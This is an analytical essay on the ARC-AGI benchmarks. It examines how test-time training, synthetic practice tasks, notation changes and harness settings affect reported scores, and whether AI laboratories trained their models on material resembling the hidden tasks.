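CompressARC, by Isaac Liao and Andrew Gu, uses the least training data of these systems. It has 76,000 parameters, starts from random weights for every puzzle, and trains on that puzzle alone for about 20 minutes. It looks for the shortest description that reproduces the puzzle's grids. For the falling puzzle, a description that gives the inputs and the rule that coloured cells fall is shorter than one that lists every cell of every output, and it also determines the missing output. Chollet and colleagues report that CompressARC scores 20 to 34% on ARC-AGI-1, with 20% on the evaluation tasks, and 4% on ARC-AGI-2.

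CompressARC scored 20% training on a single puzzle at a time, while HRM scored 31% training on 400 puzzles and 41% on 960. The comparison is loose because the two systems differ in design. The Foundation did not have time to train HRM on one puzzle at a time, but guessed that the result would be close to CompressARC's. If so, a system can solve a good part of ARC-AGI-1 with no earlier training.

These systems still contain human knowledge of ARC. CompressARC's architecture treats rotated and recoloured versions of a puzzle alike, which counts as a prior in Chollet's formula. This is even clearer in AlexNot, a program with no neural network. Case and Danger gave it pattern-matchers for core knowledge and an evolutionary search for short programs, as described in *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2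 tasks using 30 seconds of processor time per task. Combined with NVARC, it reached 31.53% on the competition leaderboard, so the two evidently solve partly different puzzles.

### Whether learning at test time counts

Competitors defend test-time training as the adaptation that ARC was designed to measure. *How to Train Your HRM* argues that training on the evaluation tasks is necessary because each involves an entirely new transformation. *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report* (2026), which describes a competition entry, gives a similar reason, that ARC tasks often use rules missing from the training data. This defence also addresses Chollet's complaint about frozen models, since these models change when they are given a new puzzle.

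The defence succeeds for training on a puzzle's own demonstration pairs, because the pairs are part of the question. A person studies them too, and a solver that works out a rule from them has learned something new. The Foundation describes HRM's training as a way of writing a program into the network's weights.

The defence does not cover the 103,000 synthetic tasks. They come from outside the puzzle being solved, and the developers created them because they knew what kind of puzzle to expect. A system like NVARC adapts to each task, but only after its developers have trained it on tasks as similar to the hidden ones as they could make them. Its score reflects both the adaptation and this earlier training.

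### What a frontier laboratory could have done

On very limited hardware, Fields Model scored 91.25% on the private ARC-AGI-2 tasks, which stay on the contest's machines. GPT-6.2 scored 95.8% on the semi-private tasks, which people find about as hard. A system can therefore come within five points of GPT-6.2 without any leak of the hidden tasks, so leaked answers are not needed to explain the frontier scores.

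Two results from NVIDIA suggest that specialised preparation can raise scores well above those of a general-purpose model. In October 2026, its general-purpose Nemotron 3.5 Super VL scored 1.9% on ARC-AGI-2, according to ARC Prize. NVARC's more specialised system, built around a 4-billion-parameter model, had scored 24.03% a year earlier. Part of the 22-point difference must come from test-time training and from combining two kinds of network, so the synthetic tasks don't account for all of it.

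Small models prepared for ARC have not come close to 90%, though. NVARC scored 24% despite training on millions of altered puzzles, and a 76-million-parameter network trained from scratch, which Faisal mentions, reached 35.69% on the 2026 public leaderboard. Frieder's 87.22% came from a large general model that could write and test code. Practice on grids is therefore unlikely to produce a frontier score without considerable general ability, unless Fields Model's code shows otherwise.

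A frontier laboratory has the general ability and can easily afford the practice, so it could have reached 95% by running a loop like the one the Foundation suspects, on a scale no competition team can match. It could also have reached 95% with little more than the ARC material on the open web. The competition systems make the first route credible, but they don't show which route any laboratory took.

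## What happens when the tasks are changed

If a model's score comes from training on ARC grids, the model should do worse when researchers change something that training relied on. Some researchers have kept the grids but changed the notation, or asked for an explanation along with the answer. The Foundation made a much larger change in March 2026, when it replaced the puzzles with games.

### Right answers from unintended rules

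*The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), from Melanie Mitchell's group, introduced a set of easier puzzles in ARC's format to test whether a solver has grasped the underlying concept. Each puzzle centres on one of 16 concepts, such as inside and outside, or above and below. That year, people did far better on these puzzles than GPT-4 and the top two programs from a 2021 ARC competition.

In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) gave three reasoning models 480 ConceptARC tasks, once as text and once as images. The models had to return an output grid and state the rule in words. The researchers compared the models' answers and rules with those of people in the 2023 study, who had seen the tasks as images. The accuracy figures count only first attempts for both people and models.

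| Solver | Text | Images | Images, with Python | Correct answers with an unintended or wrong rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 77.1% | 5.6% | 29.2% | about 27% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 4.2% | 5.8% | about 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 60.2% | 5.2% | 6.9% | about 19% |
| People | — | 73.0% | — | about 7% |

For the last column, which covers the models' text runs with Python, the researchers classified the rules by hand. In one puzzle, the intended rule is to remove the top and bottom objects. Gemini proposed removing the two smallest shapes and breaking ties by the lower colour number. This rule fitted every demonstration pair but gave the wrong test output. In another puzzle, the answer is the colour in the middle of the input. Claude looked for the colour numbers that occurred least often and returned the second smallest, which happened to be correct.

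The comparison with people is rough. The researchers could not classify 19% of the rules behind people's correct answers, and leaving those out raises the human figure to about 9%. People also never saw the digits, so they could not exploit them. Beger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has tested people on the text version, but say they are challenging the assumption that a high score on text shows humanlike abstraction.

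When tasks were presented as images, Gemini stated the intended rule for 23.5% of them but produced the correct grid for only 5.8%. Much of its failure therefore came from reading or reproducing the grid. Mitchell's group concludes that accuracy overestimates the models' grasp of the concepts with text input and underestimates it with image input.

However, a model that uses an unintended rule may have worked it out rather than remembered it. A model that sorts shapes by colour number, for example, has found a real pattern in an unfamiliar puzzle, although the pattern will fail when the colours change. Such rules are mild evidence that a model did not train on colour-shuffled puzzles like NVARC's, which should teach it to ignore the numbers. But the three models date from 2025, and laboratories may have changed their training since.

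### Punctuation marks in place of digits

In a preliminary experiment, Beger and colleagues replaced the ten digits that represent colors with punctuation marks and other symbols, so black became an exclamation mark instead of 0 and green became @ instead of 3. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.2 the public evaluation tasks twice in each notation. With the new symbols, its average score fell from 79% to 65% on ARC-AGI-1 and from 23% to 15% on ARC-AGI-2.

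The researchers attribute the drop to training on ARC tasks. That may be right, but nested lists of digits are also common in code and mathematics, so GPT-5.2 could handle them better without having seen any ARC data. Punctuation also has its own meanings in code, which may make the tasks harder. Testing several sets of symbols, or a model known to have had no ARC training, would help separate these explanations.

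Even if the whole drop came from ARC training, GPT-5.2 kept more than four fifths of its ARC-AGI-1 score in a notation it had probably never practised. It kept only two thirds of its ARC-AGI-2 score, but that drop amounts to roughly ten puzzles per run. The experiment did not change the puzzles' rules, so it could not detect practice on similar rules. GPT-5.2 solved less than a quarter of ARC-AGI-2 in the original notation, so its results may not carry over to models that solve 95%.

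### Evidence of abstraction inside the models

The best reply to Mitchell's group comes from *ConceptARC at Scale* (Mondorf, Deliège and colleagues, 2026), which shares two authors with the group. The researchers wrote a generator that combines a scene, a way of selecting objects and an action to perform on them. They used it to make 1,600 new ConceptARC-style tasks, checked each by hand, and examined how open-weight models represent the tasks internally. The representations clustered by operation, such as recolouring, removing or moving an object, even when the rules and scenes were quite different. The researchers conclude that the models form stable abstractions that generalise across tasks.

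This is good evidence that the models do more than match surface patterns. It doesn't show where the abstractions came from, since a model trained on a million grids would probably develop a category for moving objects too. The clusters also matched operations more closely than they matched the concepts that ConceptARC tests, such as inside and outside.

The best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 63% of the new tasks' test grids right, but every model solved all ten grids on fewer than 24% of the tasks. Some of these failures are probably mistakes in applying rules the models had worked out, because a solver that knew every rule but got one grid in 20 wrong would complete only 60% of the tasks. Small networks did poorly even after training on tasks from the generator. TRM, which was trained from scratch, got 7% of the test grids right, and VARC got 18%.

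### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 changes the format from puzzles to games. A player sees a grid of 64×64 cells in up to 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the controls or the goal. In a game version of the falling puzzle, the player might discover that one key makes coloured cells drop and, later, that a level ends when they fill a gap. The games require only Core Knowledge. Ten people tried each game, and at least two of them completed it on first sight.

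The Foundation made 25 public, 55 semi-private and 55 private games. The public tasks of ARC-AGI-2 had been an excellent guide to the hidden tasks, so the designers made the hidden games harder and gave them mechanics that overlap little with the public ones. A model trained on endless variations of the public games would still be tested on unfamiliar mechanics. The designers also compared the games with each other, and considered two games too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate solutions combined.

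The official leaderboard is meant for systems that nobody has specially prepared for ARC-AGI-3. According to *ARC-AGI-3*, this rules out training on lookalike games and using harnesses with built-in strategies for the games. Scores on public games don't count either, because a program that replays human moves gets 100%. The Foundation runs the tests, so it can enforce the rule on harnesses. But it has no access to the training data, and it promises to discount targeted training only "to the extent possible".

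Scores depend on how many actions a model needs compared with people. If the human baseline for a level is 10 actions and the model takes 20, the level is worth 25%:

$$\left(\frac{\text{human actions}}{\text{model actions}}\right)^2 = \left(\frac{10}{20}\right)^2 = 25\%$$

The baseline is roughly the median number of actions among people who completed the level. The Foundation stops a model at five times the baseline, when completing the level would earn only 4%. It also gives later levels more weight. A model could score 63% by completing every level with about a quarter more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline in some games and failing others, so a score is not the percentage of games won. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester would score 48% on the public games.

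### How much the harness matters

A game can take hundreds of moves, so a model's score depends heavily on what information its harness retains. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* distinguishes two official harnesses. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes the model writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses long conversations.

| Date | Model | Harness | Score on semi-private games |
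|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Official launch harness | 0.5% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Not stated | 97.7% |
| November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | Not stated | 99.1% |
| November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | Not stated | 100.0% |

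Opus 4.6 had the highest score at launch. The September figures come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The Foundation's general results list doesn't name the harness, but its entry for GPT-6 matches the Provider Adapter run, so the November scores probably come from that harness too.

Many reports mistakenly compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores came from different harnesses. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* pointed this out after TNW had made the same mistake. With the Standard harness for both, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7%, which is still a very large increase for two months.

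OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI changed two settings. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so Sol had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest moves once the record grew too long. OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised the record instead. It reported only the combined effect, so either change could have contributed most of the gain. But the model was the same in both runs, so a large part of its low score was not due to its training.

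More elaborate harnesses made a bigger difference. *Schema* (2026) had models write and test a program that simulates the game, which raised scores on the public games from 1–20% to 86–99%. In *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol reached 85.1%. These gains may not extend to the hidden games. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) also warns that Sol was released after the public games and may have been trained on them.

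That concern is weaker for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was available when the Foundation launched the benchmark and scored 0.4% on it. *DiG-bench* (2026) imitated five of the public games using short strings of text instead of grids, and Gemini completed every level. The imitations were not exact, because some of the original logic is spatial, and the public games are the easier ones. Even so, Gemini could evidently discover unexplained rules, and much of its trouble must have come from the grids or the harness. The later results make it hard to maintain the Foundation's argument at launch that neither perception nor the interface was holding models back.

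### Strong on puzzles, weak on games

Some models still do well on ARC-AGI-2 but badly on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3, according to ARC Prize. An October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 78.1% and 5.8%. Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9% on ARC-AGI-2, only about two points more than Inkling, but 72.4% on ARC-AGI-3.

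Heavy practice on grid puzzles would produce a profile like Inkling's, because that practice would help much less in an interactive game. But the results list doesn't show whether Inkling and Sonnet used the same harness, and changing the harness moved Astra's score by 37 points. Inkling 2 Small is also a smaller model, which may transform one grid correctly and still lose track of a game over hundreds of moves.

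GPT-5.6 scored 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. But changing two settings nearly tripled its score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games, so a low ARC-AGI-3 score is poor evidence that a model's ARC-AGI-2 score came from training on ARC-style tasks.

### Whether laboratories practised on similar games

High ARC-AGI-3 scores could again reflect contamination if laboratories trained their models on similar games. In a Fast Company interview excerpted by wjfox and funkervogt in *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) News and Discussions*, Chollet said he believed OpenAI had spent "tens of millions" on computing in 2025 to train models for ARC-AGI-2, using the public puzzles to generate more. He expected the same to happen with ARC-AGI-3, though it would be harder and more expensive. His claim about OpenAI is more specific than the accusations in the Foundation's papers, and the excerpt includes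 no evidence for it.

Chollet also forecast in February 2026 that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and that scores would rise fast if laboratories targeted it. Astra took about six months from the launch. Hacker News commenters replying to intenex quoted both the forecast and Chollet's reaction that progress had been about twice as fast as he anticipated. Because his timing depended on targeting, the early result fits either heavy targeting or faster general progress. He does not accuse OpenAI of targeting the games in the quoted reaction.

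Games suit automated training almost as well as grids do, since software can detect when a player completes a level. Inventing games is harder, and the Foundation's own studio often found it more difficult to think of new ones than to program them. A laboratory may also have improved its models' play without copying ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI promoted Astra as a model for operating computers, and navigating unfamiliar software also takes exploration, memory and planning. OpenAI's denial that it targeted ARC-AGI-3 covered only the harness settings.

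Astra's play is the best available evidence of how it approached the levels. With the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 52% fewer per level on average. This rules out blind trial and error but not prior practice, because an experienced player also needs to explore less in a new game than a beginner does.

Astra's notes are more revealing, because they suggest it was working out how each game behaved. In one game, it recorded the lengths of coloured mechanisms and planned which to extend and which to retract, using a shorthand it had devised. In another, it tracked its position, its direction and what it was carrying. A model replaying a stored solution would have little use for such notes, although training on other games could have taught Astra what to write down. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longtime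 critic of language models, found the symbolic notes impressive and called their robustness the key unknown.

With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% using the Provider Adapter. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% at "none" but only 17.5% at "low". A likely explanation is that Astra moved its reasoning into its visible notes when hidden reasoning was off, and the Standard harness keeps those notes. If so, Astra also did a good deal of reasoning to score 96.7%, despite the "none" setting.

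Since the hidden games share few mechanics with the public ones, Astra probably had to infer many of their rules during play. Practice could have made it better at exploring and keeping notes, which are broader skills than solving one family of grid puzzles. A laboratory that trained its model on enough lookalike games might still have covered many of the hidden mechanics by chance, and no one could tell without examining the training data.

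### The Foundation's verdict and its next benchmark

The Foundation called Astra a step change in capability and "meaningful progress towards generalization". Its analysis of the model did not mention the possibility of targeted training. It also declined to call Astra AGI, and Knoop wrote that there was not yet enough evidence to do so. Foundation staff had taken a consistent position before Astra's result. In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, the game developer Lukas Donkers said that saturating the benchmark would not mean AGI had arrived.

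The Foundation's main reservation is that the games are small and closed. Their rules are fixed, the same action in the same situation always has the same effect, and each level has a definite goal. For its next benchmarks, the Foundation is considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build better ones. Its analysis of Astra gives no name or date for these plans. Open-ended work would be harder to practise for in an automated loop because software would have no stored answer or winning position to check against, but the Foundation would have the same difficulty scoring it.
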